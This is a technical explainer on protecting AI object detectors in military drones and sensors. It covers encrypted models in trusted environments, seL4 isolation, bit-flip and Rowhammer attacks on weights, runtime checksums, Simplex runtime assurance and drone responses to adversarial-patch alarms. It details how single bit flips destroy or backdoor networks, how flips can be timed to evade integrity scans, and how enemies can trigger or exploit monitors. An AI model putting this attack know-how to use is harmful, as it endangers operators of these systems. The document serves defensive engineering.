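A signature doesn't hide the model, so an enemy who reads the storage chip gets an exact copy of the weights and can use it to design an adversarial patch. Encryption prevents this only if the enemy can't read the key, which is usually kept in a trusted execution environment. This is a part of the processor whose code and data the main operating system cannot read or change. On Arm chips it is generally TrustZone, which divides the system into a Secure World and a Normal World.

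*VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) reports how much time this protection takes on a microcontroller with a Cortex-M33 processor. Once per session, the device took 77 milliseconds to check, decrypt and load 39.5 KB of private model data. After that, protecting the model added 0.83 milliseconds to an inference of 1,161 milliseconds. The STM32F303RC described earlier has an older Cortex-M4 without TrustZone, so the ground sensor would need a different chip. Nobody seems to have published comparable timings for a Jetson.

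Keeping the model secret makes adversarial attacks harder but does not stop them. *TEE-X* (Wilson, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) lists a 99% success rate for an adversarial attack on an image classifier when the attacker has the model, and 60% for a black-box attack.

An enemy can also learn about an encrypted model by using it. Huckelberry and colleagues did this when they trained their substitute on 50,000 labels produced by a model. Kiri and colleagues limit this with a counter in the Secure World, which blocks further inferences once the device reaches its allowance. If a ground sensor classifies 500 vehicles a day for three weeks, an allowance of 12,000 inferences covers the mission and gives an enemy less than a quarter of that number of labels. The method doesn't suit a drone that processes 30 frames a second, because the drone performs 50,000 inferences in 28 minutes of normal flight.

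### Running the model inside the trusted environment

Ordinary software could still read a decrypted model in working memory. Running the whole model inside the trusted environment avoids this, but secure memory is limited and the GPU is usually outside it.

Wilson and colleagues ran DeiT-Small, an image classifier, on a Jetson AGX Xavier. Classifying one image took 4.43 seconds on a single processor core inside TrustZone and 1.02 seconds on the GPU. They then compressed the model from 83 MB to 3.5 MB and rewrote the arithmetic to handle four numbers at a time. These changes cut the time inside TrustZone to 1.08 seconds and lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 96.5%.

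They conclude that the protected model is about as fast as one running on the GPU, but the GPU time they report looks far too long. DeiT-Small needs roughly 4.6 billion multiplications per image, which the Xavier's GPU should finish in tens of milliseconds. Giving up the GPU therefore probably slows a well-optimised model much more than they report. Even the reported speed of one image a second is too slow for a drone avoiding obstacles.

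If a model doesn't fit in the device's secure memory, engineers can put only some of its layers there. Kiri and colleagues' chip has 64 KB of secure memory, and their model is 76 KB. They encrypted the last three layers, about half the model, and left the others readable. An attacker who copies the readable layers only has to train replacements for the last three, and can design an adversarial patch to disrupt the features that the readable layers compute. Kiri and colleagues' system can also protect a whole model, because it decrypts the encrypted part into ordinary memory and temporarily blocks other software from reading that memory.

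Splitting a model also slows it down, because data has to cross the boundary during each inference. Wilson and colleagues found that split models ran noticeably slower than a model running entirely on the GPU. Kiri and colleagues point out that dividing a model into many small pieces on a microcontroller gives the best protection but makes the processor stall at every crossing.

Researchers have also built trusted environments that include an Arm GPU. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) notes that most of these prototypes isolate the GPU's memory without encrypting it. Isolation stops other software from reading the model, but it may not stop someone who connects equipment to the memory chips.

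### Isolating the monitor

Signed software can still contain bugs. If the monitor and the detector are parts of the same program, an attacker who exploits a bug in the detector can disable both. The monitor should therefore run separately, with its own memory, and the detector should have no permission to change it.

An operating system normally enforces this separation, but a large one such as Linux has many bugs. The seL4 microkernel is a much smaller core that lets programs communicate only through channels the designer has approved. Its developers proved mathematically that the code enforces these limits. A complete Linux system can run on top of seL4 in a virtual machine, which still confines an attacker who takes over Linux.

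The US military research agency DARPA tested this approach on aircraft in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). According to DARPA, a red team could take over the vehicles remotely at the start. Engineers then rebuilt critical software on a quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can also carry pilots. Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*, a project history, records that in 2015 the engineers gave the red team a Linux virtual machine on the quadcopter to attack, so the team started from inside the aircraft's computer.

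For the final test, the red team attacked the helicopter in flight with two pilots aboard. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Cyber-defense software in the real world* (2019) describes attacks using rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick inserted during maintenance. These attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect safe flight. The pilots noticed no difference in how the protected helicopter flew, which suggests that the protection's overhead was tolerable but doesn't measure it.

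An isolated component can still send false data if it is compromised. Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) explains that the helicopter's camera can lock onto a point on the ground and guide the aircraft into an orbit around it. An attacker who controls such a camera can send a false position through an approved channel. A painted truck causes a similar problem without any hacking, so the system needs input checks as well as isolation.

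CSIRO's *Starting 2017 off strong* (2017) reports that seL4 also ran on two US Army ground vehicles: a small robot and a heavy transporter. In 2021, DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON conference to attack the quadcopter, and Gernot (2021) reported that they failed. In a simulation that included real hardware, Collins Aerospace (2025) ran unmodified software for a multi-drone surveillance mission in a virtual machine on seL4.

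### How a flipped bit can wreck a network

The seL4 proof assumes that the hardware works correctly. Attackers can sometimes violate that assumption with Rowhammer, in which a program accesses rows of memory so rapidly that electrical charge leaks from neighbouring rows and flips some of their bits. The program doesn't need permission to write to the memory it changes, but it must run on the same computer. The program might arrive in a tampered software library.

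Rowhammer works on DRAM, the type of working memory in a Jetson. The STM32F303RC keeps its weights in flash storage and a different kind of working memory, so an attacker would need another method, such as disturbing the chip's power supply.

A bit-flip attack changes single bits of a model's stored weights so that it misbehaves. The damage depends on how the computer stores the numbers. A standard 32-bit number has a sign bit, eight exponent bits that set its size and 23 bits for the remaining digits:

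$$w = \pm(1 + \text{fraction}) \times 2^{E - 127}$$

In the toy detector, a weight of 0.1 is about 1.6 × 2⁻⁴, so the exponent $E$ is 123, or 01111011 in binary. Flipping the first bit gives 11111011, or 251, and the weight becomes 1.6 × 2¹²⁴, about 3.4 × 10³⁷. In every frame where that pixel is not completely black, it now outweighs the other 399 and the detector reports a truck. Deep networks can fail similarly. *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019) examined 19 models and found that most had at least one weight where a single flip reduced the model's accuracy by over 90%.

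An 8-bit weight has no exponent. *ROBBIN* (2026) gives its value as

$$w = \Delta\left(-2^7 b_7 + \sum_{i=0}^{6} 2^i b_i\right)$$

where $b_0$ to $b_7$ are the bits and $\Delta$ is the scale. The largest change from one flip is 128 steps. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, give the example of a stored 85 that becomes −43. If the toy detector uses a scale of 0.001, it stores a weight of 0.1 as 100. Flipping the top bit changes this to −28, or −0.028, which lowers the score by at most 0.128. The truck's score falls from 0.5 to no less than 0.372, so the detector still finds it. Four such flips on white pixels would hide the truck.

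Quantization protects better against accidental bit flips than against deliberate ones. *RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) reports that ten carefully chosen flips reduced an 8-bit ResNet-18's accuracy from about 70% to 0.18%. It cites earlier work in which 100 random flips lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Quantized models also keep a few numbers at higher precision, such as biases, the constants that a layer adds to its results. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, flipped one random bit at a time in another 8-bit ResNet-18. The median loss of accuracy was 75 percentage points for a flip in the high-precision numbers and zero for a flip in the 8-bit weights. An attacker who targets the biases needs to know the model's structure but not its weights, so encrypting the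 weights on disk does not prevent this attack. Clipping unusually large activations, a common defence, did not reduce the attack's success rate.

Abumandour and colleagues carried out the attack on an Intel server, and it is unclear how easily it would work on a drone's board. The CPU and GPU in a Jetson share memory, which is a reason for concern. In *BridgeHammer*, Wang, Roy and Fei (2026) used a program on an Intel processor to corrupt weights that the built-in GPU then read. The altered models gave the attacker's chosen answer for 89% of images containing a trigger pattern and still averaged 86% accuracy on ordinary images. Wang and colleagues left tests on a Jetson to future work.

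Flipped bits can also cause the delays described in the previous section, without any change to the image. In *Bit-Flip Induced Latency Attacks in Object Detection* (WACV 2025), Sistla, Wen and colleagues altered a detector's weights to raise the confidence of background boxes. With 31 flips, the average number of candidates that YOLOv3 passed to NMS rose from 125 to 38,457, and the latency rose from 3.5 to 71.6 milliseconds, which is longer than two frames at 30 frames a second. The team did not carry out the flips in real memory. A cap on the candidates entering NMS should limit this attack too, provided the attacker can't alter the cap.

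Bit-flip attacks remain difficult to carry out. TechRepublic's *AI Security Threat OneFlip Could Make Medical Devices, Self-Driving Cars Vulnerable* quotes the researchers behind one such attack, who judge the practical risk low. The article adds that a state-funded attacker would have a better chance of succeeding, and a military system has to expect such attackers. But an enemy who can already run programs on a drone usually has easier ways to disable it, so it makes sense to secure the software first.

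### Checking weights during operation

Secure boot checks the model file once, before Rowhammer can change the copy in memory. *BridgeHammer* corrupted the weights after the software loaded them, just before inference began. Wang and colleagues note that hashing the weights immediately before inference would detect the change.

Hashing a whole model for every frame may take too long, so an engineer might spread the work over several frames. If a detector has 8 MB of weights and the processor has time to hash 4 MB a second, a full pass takes 2 seconds. If the software compares a single hash at the end of each pass, a weight near the beginning can change just after the scan reads it and stay undetected for almost 4 seconds. Hashing the model in 128 blocks of 64 KB reduces the longest gap to about 2 seconds. The 128 reference hashes need only 4 KB, at 32 bytes each.

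| Scan rate | Longest time unchecked, in blocks | Frames at 30 a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MB/s | 8 s | 240 |
| 4 MB/s | 2 s | 60 |
| 40 MB/s | 0.2 s | 6 |
| 240 MB/s | 0.033 s | 1 |

Sixty bad frames could be harmless while a drone is counting trucks but could cause a crash if it is flying towards a wall. An attacker may also time the bit flips to fall between checks.

Li and colleagues instead check each group of weights as the processor loads it for inference. The software adds up the weights in a group and keeps two bits of the sum $M$ as a signature:

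$$S_A = \lfloor M/256 \rfloor \bmod 2, \qquad S_B = \lfloor M/128 \rfloor \bmod 2$$

Suppose a group contains the stored weights 3, −5, 10 and 20. The sum is 28, so both signature bits are 0. Flipping the top bit of the 10 turns it into −118 and the sum into −100, which changes both signature bits to 1. Flipping a lower bit to turn the 10 into 26 raises the sum to 44 and leaves the signature unchanged. The method is designed to catch top-bit flips because they do the most damage. A secret key reverses the signs of some weights before the addition, and each group combines weights from scattered places, so an attacker can't easily choose two flips that cancel.

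On ResNet-18, this partial checksum caught 9.6 of 10 malicious flips on average. The software then set every weight in the affected groups to zero, which raised accuracy from 0.18% to 61–66%, depending on group size. The table compares the checksum's overhead with that of a cyclic redundancy check (CRC), a standard error-detecting code.

| | ResNet-20 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Inference without a check | 66.3 ms | 3.268 s |
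| Time added by partial checksum | 3.5 ms | 0.060 s |
| Time added by CRC | 17.9 ms | 0.317 s |
| Storage for partial checksum | 8.2 KB | 5.6 KB |
| Storage for CRC | 28.7 KB | 36.4 KB |

The partial checksum lengthened inference by 5.3% and 1.8%, and CRC lengthened it by 27% and 10%. These timings come from a simulated chip with eight Cortex-M4F cores running at 1 GHz. This chip is far faster than the real microcontroller described earlier, so the percentages are more useful than the absolute times.

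Attackers who know about the checksum can target the next bit down. Li and colleagues estimate that they would need about 30 flips instead of 10 to do similar damage to ResNet-20, and a third signature bit would detect those as well. A more serious gap is that the method protects only the 8-bit weights, not the biases that Abumandour and colleagues attacked. High-precision numbers made up between 0.2% and 9.7% of the stored bits in their six image and speech networks. At 0.2%, an 8 MB model has 16 KB of them, and hashing them before every frame takes 0.4 milliseconds at 40 MB a second. A slower scan can cover the rest of the model.

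The scan has to read the copy of the weights that the GPU uses. NVIDIA's software converts a model before running it, so the hash of that copy won't match the hash of the original file. Harmless images can't cause false alarms because they don't change the weights, but an occasional random memory error can.

### Attestation to a remote operator

Attestation lets an operator check remotely what software a device is running. The operator sends the device a random number. The device's trusted environment hashes the installed software, signs the hash together with the number, and sends back the result. The operator compares the hash with a known good value. Because the number is new each time, an attacker can't reuse an old reply.

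This proves what software is installed but not that a particular result came from it. Kiri and colleagues therefore attach a signed proof to each result, showing that the right model processed an image taken directly from the camera. If an enemy uses malware to replace a ground sensor's model or forge its reports, the proof will be missing or invalid. A physical decoy, such as a plywood truck parked in front of the camera, will not invalidate the proof.

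Signing took 230 milliseconds, about 20% of the inference time. The chip also ignores all interrupts during an inference, which lasts more than a second, so it could not fly a drone at the same time. *OAT* (2018), which attests what an embedded device did during an operation, found that starting and finishing an attestation took far longer than each brief switch into the Secure World. Attesting one long operation therefore takes less time than attesting many short ones.

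A ground sensor can attach an attestation proof to each radio report, though this uses some battery life. A jammed drone can't reach its operator, so attestation is most useful just before launch and after the drone returns.

### When the enemy has the device

Armies routinely take apart the weapons they recover. *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI* (Khrystoforov, 2025) describes an infrared camera and a Jetson Orin found in a Russian drone shot down in June 2025. *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile* (Ukrainska Pravda, August 2026) reports a Jetson Orin in a missile as well.

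Many of the protections above assume the attacker works through software. Kiri and colleagues consider an enemy who copies the storage chip, but exclude one who measures the processor's power draw or injects faults. An enemy who has the device on a bench has time for both. MITRE's *TID-105* explains that a brief, precisely timed disturbance can make a processor skip a secure boot check. Finding the right timing usually takes many attempts, but an enemy can practise on boards bought from a shop.

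Some flaws also cannot be repaired. Katze's *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain* describes one in the permanent start-up code of every Tegra X2, the chip in the older Jetson TX2. Even a flaw that NVIDIA has fixed, such as the one Kaiser found, remains in a captured drone with old software, because the enemy can block updates.

Disk encryption is especially hard to secure on an unattended vehicle because the vehicle has to unlock its own disk whenever it starts. An enemy can switch it on and try to intercept the key. A drone's crew could load the key before each flight and keep it only in working memory, which loses its contents soon after the power goes off, but the drone could not then reload its model after a power failure in the air. This option is less practical for a ground sensor that has to restart by itself during a mission lasting weeks.

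Each vehicle should have its own keys, so that breaking into one vehicle doesn't let the enemy impersonate the others or decrypt their files. Separate keys don't keep the model secret, though, because every vehicle carries the same weights. If a device goes missing, its owners should revoke its keys and assume the enemy can build white-box attacks on every vehicle running that model.

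## Choosing what the system does after an alarm

An alarm protects the vehicle only if it changes what the vehicle does next. After a monitor flags a camera frame, a drone could ignore that frame, slow down, ask its operator or fly home, and a bad choice can harm the mission more than the attack would have. Engineers have well-tested methods for choosing a response to a possible crash, but their methods for responding to a possible wrong label are much weaker.

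### The Simplex architecture

A common design is the Simplex architecture, which researchers developed in the 1990s to test new controllers safely. An advanced controller that nobody can fully verify runs the vehicle most of the time, with a much simpler, verifiable controller as the fallback. A monitor checks whether the vehicle is nearing a limit, such as the ground or a no-fly zone, and a switch gives control to the fallback while recovery is still possible. The fallback often just halts the vehicle, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025).

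US fighter jets carry a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in which the human pilot is the untrusted controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how it saved a student F-16 pilot who passed out in a hard turn in May 2016. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

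Their paper is a review led by the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), and a control engineering magazine published the final version in 2023. According to the paper, the design appeals to AI developers because the safety argument rests on the monitor, the switch and the fallback, so engineers can retrain or replace the AI without redoing that argument. But those three components have to meet the safety standard that the AI would otherwise have to meet.

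### The last safe moment to switch

A vehicle can be within its limits and already beyond saving. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. The monitor therefore has to compare the distance that remains with the distance the vehicle needs to stop:

$$d = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Here $v$ is the speed, $a$ is the braking rate, and $\tau$ is the delay between when the monitor should react and when the vehicle starts to slow down.

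Suppose a quadcopter flies towards a boundary at 15 metres a second. It can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and the delay is 0.2 seconds. It covers 3 metres during the delay and 22.5 metres while braking, so the switch has to happen at least 25.5 metres from the boundary. If the boundary is 100 metres away, the system has about five seconds before it must switch.

The formula assumes a constant speed during the delay, but a faulty or compromised controller might accelerate the drone. At 5 metres per second squared, the drone would reach 16 metres per second before braking and need 28.7 metres in total to stop. Wind and errors in the measured position require a further margin.

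A slow monitor also increases the drone's stopping distance. With the 0.78-second delay of Chattopadhyay and colleagues' patch filter, that distance would be 34.2 metres.

A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its fallback is usually to fly in a circle, which it can do safely for a long time. At 20 metres a second and a bank angle of 45 degrees, the circle has a radius of about 41 metres. An aircraft heading straight for the boundary has to begin the turn at least about 45 metres away, which includes the 4 metres it travels during a delay of 0.2 seconds.

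The same arithmetic applies when a sensor fails. *Assurance and Security for AI CPS* (De Niz, 2022) gives the example of a drone with a sonar and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The lidar detects obstacles 20 metres away and the sonar 5 metres away. The drone can brake at 10 metres per second squared, so it can safely fly at up to 20 metres a second with the lidar and 10 with the sonar. If the lidar fails at full speed, the drone takes 15 metres to slow to 10 metres a second, and the sonar takes over with 5 metres left. This uses the lidar's full 20-metre range and leaves no room for delay. A delay of 0.1 seconds would lower the safe speeds to about 19 and 9 metres a second.

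Switching much earlier than necessary is safe but interrupts the mission. To find an acceptable moment for Auto GCAS, engineers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. From the results, they decided that an automatic recovery was acceptable if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot in a later study thought that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off.

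### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

Simplex replaces the advanced controller's command completely. A newer kind of safety filter changes the command only as much as necessary. At each step it solves

$$u_{\text{act}} = \arg\min_{u} \lVert u - u_{\text{des}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to the safety limits}$$

where $u_{\text{des}}$ is the command the controller wants and $u_{\text{act}}$ is the closest safe command.

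Suppose the quadcopter is 10 metres from the boundary. Ignoring delay, it can still stop if it approaches at no more than $\sqrt{2 \times 5 \times 10}$ = 10 metres a second. If the AI commands 12 metres a second towards the boundary and 6 along it, the filter can reduce the 12 to 10 and leave the 6 unchanged. The drone keeps scouting along the boundary, whereas a Simplex fallback would have stopped it. Hobbs and colleagues note that these filters react more smoothly than a switch but generally need more computation. An engineer might therefore prefer the switch on a small board.

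### What has flown and what is planned

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269-21, sets out a runtime assurance architecture that developers can use when seeking approval for an aircraft. It covers drones of all sizes, and a human can act as either the advanced controller or the fallback. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, explain the reasoning behind the standard, working from a late draft. An input manager checks incoming data before the other trusted components use it. Every condition in which the AI may operate needs a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a fallback that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the developer must supply it or forbid the AI from operating in that condition.

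Several monitors may call for different fallbacks at once, so the standard requires a clear order of priority. The order can have side effects. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design that deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would, so it might cross a no-fly boundary to avoid hitting the ground.

The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University has worked on protecting the fallback from attack. De Niz (2020), in *Runtime-Assurance for AI*, notes that a correct command can still cause a crash if it arrives too late, so protecting the fallback's memory isn't enough. De Niz, Andersson and colleagues, in *Mixed-Trust Computing for Real-Time Systems*, therefore use two small programs called enforcers. The logical enforcer replaces unsafe commands. The temporal enforcer issues a safe command, such as "hover", if no approved command arrives in time. It runs beneath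 the main operating system with its own timer, which malicious software in that system cannot switch off.

In tests, the design ran on a Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap single-board computer, and sent a velocity command to the flight controller every 50 milliseconds. In a separate test that deliberately crashed the operating system, the trusted programs kept running. The first trusted command came almost two periods after the last normal one, because normal commands tend to go out early in a period and trusted ones at the end. With a 50-millisecond period, that gap could approach 100 milliseconds. A drone flying at 15 metres a second covers 1.5 metres in that time, which the stopping distance has to include.

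Shield AI, a US company whose Hivemind software flies military drones, is building a commercial system to the ASTM standard. *Resilient Shield* (Logan, 2025) describes three flight tests. In June 2025, the ground-collision monitor gave "Pull Up" alerts aboard a Cessna 170. In August, it intervened when Hivemind steered a remote-control aircraft towards simulated terrain. In November, the company tested ground avoidance combined with separation from other aircraft, including a case where the system had to avoid terrain as well as traffic on the right. The system detected traffic with an ADS-B transceiver, which receives the positions that other aircraft broadcast. An enemy drone would have no reason to broadcast its position, so the test provides little evidence about whether the system could avoid one.

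| System | Tested | Planned or still experimental |
|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | In service; had saved 13 lives and 12 aircraft by June 2023 | Versions for small drones were experimental in 2021 |
| AFRL-related work on the X-62A and a Learjet | Limits on flight, with a human pilot as the fallback | Keeping the AI inside an area on a map, as of 2023 |
| SEI enforcers | Hovering after software failures, with real computers and a simulated drone | A full attack on a drone in flight |
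| Shield AI | Three flight tests in 2025 | Avoiding aircraft that don't broadcast their position; release to customers by mid-2026 |

The figures for Auto GCAS and the account of the two test aircraft come from *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance* (Castrejon, 2023). *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) covers the use of the newer safety filters on the X-62A, a modified F-16 also known as VISTA. The Software Engineering Institute has videos of an enforcer catching a falling drone and of a drone hovering after its operating system crashed.

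Other projects are at an earlier stage. The United States and Japan are developing runtime assurance for drones under an initiative called SAMURAI, according to the Royal Australian Air Force. *Honeywell Aerospace, Shield AI collaborate to advance development of autonomous aircraft* (Hasson, 2026) announces an agreement to build trusted flight software on Shield AI's development kit but reports no flight results. The tests in the table concern unsafe movement and software failure, so they do not show that a fallback can handle an adversarial image.

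### Why a wrong label is harder to correct

A simple program can check whether a drone is about to cross a boundary, because the answer follows from the laws of motion. No comparable law defines what a tank looks like, so a program that could reliably tell tanks from other objects in any picture would itself be an object detector, with the same weaknesses as the one it was checking. If engineers had a simple, verified detector, they would use it in place of the AI.

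Researchers have adapted Simplex to part of the problem. *Perception Simplex* (2022) pairs a self-driving car's neural network with a simple lidar program that checks only whether an obstacle exists. The program guarantees detection when an obstacle's height $y$ and distance $x$ satisfy

$$y \ge kx + b$$

where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the program's settings. With illustrative values of 0.01 for $k$ and 0.2 metres for $b$, the car is sure to detect anything at least half a metre high at 30 metres. Combining this range with the stopping distance gives a safe top speed. If the neural network misses an obstacle and a collision is likely, the lidar program takes over. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) applies the idea to air taxis.

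The lidar program can stop the car before it hits a truck, but it can't tell a truck from a tank. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes this limit and that the only available response is a full stop, which can make the car overcautious.

The system can also use physical size to rule out some labels. From 80 metres up, a camera with a 60-degree field of view and an image 640 pixels wide covers about 14 centimetres of ground per pixel. A tank 7 metres long should span about 48 pixels, so an object labelled "tank" that spans only 12 is almost certainly mislabelled. A full-size plywood decoy would pass this test, so passing it doesn't establish that a label is correct.

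The ASTM rule implies that an AI should not be allowed to act on a label by itself if no monitor can tell when the label is wrong or no fallback can make the situation safe. A scouting drone can safely fall back to sending the picture without the label. A system that acts on its own identifications must be able to refrain from acting, and an alarm should never make it more likely to act.

### Responses to an alarm about an image

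The mildest response is to discard the flagged frame and rely on the tracker, which can bridge only short gaps. A vehicle driving at 15 metres a second moves 45 metres in three seconds, and it may also turn. Rejecting bad data can therefore also do harm. *Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms* (2026) tested this on a scheduler that uses a language model to direct a group of drones. Some checks cut the attack success rate to near zero, but performance could get worse because the system replaced rejected observations with old ones. Two additions limited the decline: a better fallback that used memory of earlier observations, and a rule against leaving any part of the system without service. An assessor should therefore measure the effect of the response separately from the detection rate.

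A second sensor can replace the suspect one, as the sonar did for the lidar. The system then needs operating limits suited to the replacement, since a drone that switches to a shorter-range sensor also has to slow down. A thermal camera is a poor replacement for a visible-light camera in daylight if the enemy may have a board that fools both.

Slowing down gives every check more time. Suppose a drone has a clear view for 20 metres and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, it can fly safely at up to 13.7 metres per second. If it waits 0.78 seconds for the patch filter, the limit falls to 10.8. That seems a small loss of speed for a thorough check during a suspected attack, although a slower drone is easier to shoot down and uses more battery to cover the same route.

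If the system withholds the identification, the drone reports "unidentified vehicle" with a picture and a position. The drone loses no time, and someone can examine the picture later. This works only if the detector still finds the object. When a patch hides a truck completely, there may be no bounding box to relabel, so the drone should save the whole flagged frame.

Asking a person adds judgement that no onboard program has, but it needs a working link and a deadline. Suppose a drone circles for up to 20 seconds while it waits for an answer. If none arrives, it should do what it would have done without a link, and an engineer has to choose that default before the mission.

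Returning home has the most serious drawbacks of any response. If a drone has 30 minutes of battery and its target is 10 minutes away, one needless return wastes the whole flight. The route may also lead an enemy to the crew.

| Response | Where it fits best | If the radio link is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the frame | Counting or following vehicles through a brief disturbance | No change |
| Rely on another sensor | Avoiding obstacles | No change |
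| Slow down | Flying or driving near obstacles | No change |
| Withhold the identification | Scouting, and any task where someone acts on the label | Store the picture and deliver it later |
| Ask a person | Serious decisions with time to spare | Use the default chosen before the mission |
| Return home | Evidence of tampering, or a failure that makes the mission pointless | Possible only with trustworthy navigation |

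The hidden ground sensor can't slow down or return to base. After an alarm, it can take another picture, mark its report as doubtful and attach a small image if the battery allows. If it has no link, it can store the report and try sending it again later.

The right response also depends on what caused the alarm. If the detector's weights fail a hash check, a new view of the truck won't help. The software should stop using the detector, reload a signed copy and repeat the hash check. If the second check fails, the drone should finish the flight without the detector.

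### Alarms the enemy wants

An enemy who can't fool the detector may still be able to trigger the monitor. If any alarm sends the drone home, a printed board that triggers the monitor protects a road as well as a patch that fools the detector. The board may also be easier to make, because it only has to look suspicious. *α³-SecBench* (2026), a set of security tests for drones controlled by language models, includes a related attack in which false obstacles cause needless evasive manoeuvres.

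Visible reactions also help the enemy learn. If the drone turns away whenever its monitor raises an alarm, someone on the ground can try different boards and see which ones make it turn away. They can also find designs that don't trigger the monitor, which helps them build an adaptive attack. A drone that withholds an identification without visibly reacting doesn't give them this feedback.

Engineers can limit rapid switching with hysteresis, a higher threshold for starting a response than for ending it. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm above 0.6, and a board moving in the wind produces scores of 0.58, 0.61, 0.59 and 0.62. With one threshold, the drone enters its fallback twice in four frames. If the response ends only when the score drops below 0.4, the drone enters its fallback once and stays in it. Hobbs et al. and Nagarajan et al. both recommend preventing rapid switching, which can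 wear out motors and other moving parts.

An enemy can also exploit hysteresis. One glimpse of a suspicious board could start the fallback, and a much weaker pattern could then keep the score above 0.4. A latched design, which stays in the fallback until it meets a separate release condition, can be worse. If an operator has to reset it, an enemy who also jams the link can keep the drone in its fallback for the rest of the flight. It therefore makes sense to require several suspicious frames before starting any disruptive response, and to let the drone try normal operation again after a set time or in another place.

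Graded responses reduce what the enemy gains from each alarm. The scouting drone from the threat table might use the following scheme, in which the times are illustrative.

| Evidence | Response | Return to normal |
|---|---|---|
| One suspicious frame | Ignore new detections in that frame | At the next clean frame |
| Most frames suspicious for 1 second | Withhold identifications, save pictures and run the slower patch filter | After 3 clean seconds |
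| Still suspicious after 10 seconds | Look again from another height and angle, then continue along the road | After leaving the area |
| Weights fail the hash check twice | Switch off the detector and return home | After inspection on the ground |

Only the response in the last row ends the mission, and a printed board cannot trigger it. The response in the third row relies on the fact that a patch's effect depends on distance and angle. An enemy could still place boards every few hundred metres, but this would only slow the drone and leave some pictures unlabelled. If several stretches of road produce alarms, the pattern is also useful intelligence.

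An early enough warning leaves time to try mild responses first. *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) detected gradual faults in a simulated drone's motion sensor and control timing 4.9 to 7.3 seconds before the flight became visibly unstable. A drone braking from 15 metres a second at 5 metres per second squared stops in three seconds, so even with the shortest warning it would have stopped almost two seconds before that point. The method does not identify the cause, and an adversarial image can change a label in a single frame with no such warning.

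### Groups of drones

When many drones run the same software, one alarm can produce the same response in all of them. *Building Safer Collectives of Autonomous Robots with Secure Runtime Assurance*, from TII, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, describes a light show of 500 drones in Melbourne in July 2023. After a technical fault, as many as 440 attempted emergency landings in a river, and almost 350 sank. Landing is a reasonable fallback over a field, but landing in the river destroyed most of the fleet.

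TII proposes three levels of decision-making. Each drone handles local problems, a more capable drone combines reports from its group, and a ground station makes the final decisions. Each alarm gets one of four severity grades, which determines how far up it is sent. A small calibration error gets the lowest grade, a brief loss of contact the second, and GPS jamming of part of the group the third. Alarms of the highest grade, such as one for a cyberattack on the whole group's control system, go straight to the ground station.

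That last rule is a weakness in war, since the worst attacks are likely to coincide with jamming. Each drone needs to be allowed to take a safe action on its own if the ground station doesn't answer. TII's paper describes a design and does not report how well it performed.

A warning from one drone can help the others avoid the same patch, but if they all react to it, an alarm on one board can turn back the whole group. A sensible compromise is to share the location of the suspicious object and have each drone look for itself before doing anything drastic, such as turning back. Drones with the same detector and monitor may still make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

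### When the model and the fallback fail together

Simplex protects against anything the advanced controller might do, but only if the monitor has accurate data on the vehicle's position and motion. An enemy can corrupt that data by spoofing GPS, or broadcasting false satellite signals. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025) lists drifting and landing in the wrong place among the effects of spoofing on drones.

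Suppose a false signal makes the quadcopter appear 50 metres further from the boundary than it is. The AI navigates by that position, and the monitor uses it to time the switch to the fallback. The monitor switches when the drone appears to be 25.5 metres short of the boundary, but the drone is actually 24.5 metres beyond it. The fallback then brakes, and the drone stops 50 metres on the wrong side even though every component has worked as designed. "Return home" would fail in a similar way, because the drone would fly to a point 50 metres from its crew, or much further if the enemy kept changing the signal.

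Simple checks catch crude spoofing. If the position jumps by 50 metres between two readings 0.2 seconds apart, the implied speed is 250 metres a second, which no small quadcopter can reach. An enemy who shifts the position by 1 metre a second passes that check and still creates a 50-metre error in 50 seconds. An independent estimate of speed, for example from a camera pointing at the ground, might reveal the slow shift if it is accurate enough, and the enemy would then have to deceive the camera as well.

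Auto GCAS does not start a recovery when a system it depends on has failed, because a manoeuvre based on false readings could fly the jet into the ground. The pilot can still fly the jet, but a drone has no pilot on board. If a drone followed the same rule, an enemy could switch off its protection by disrupting its position signal. The drone needs a further fallback that doesn't use the suspect signal, such as using its motion sensors to slow down and a barometer to hold height. Motion sensors drift, so this fallback works only for a limited time.

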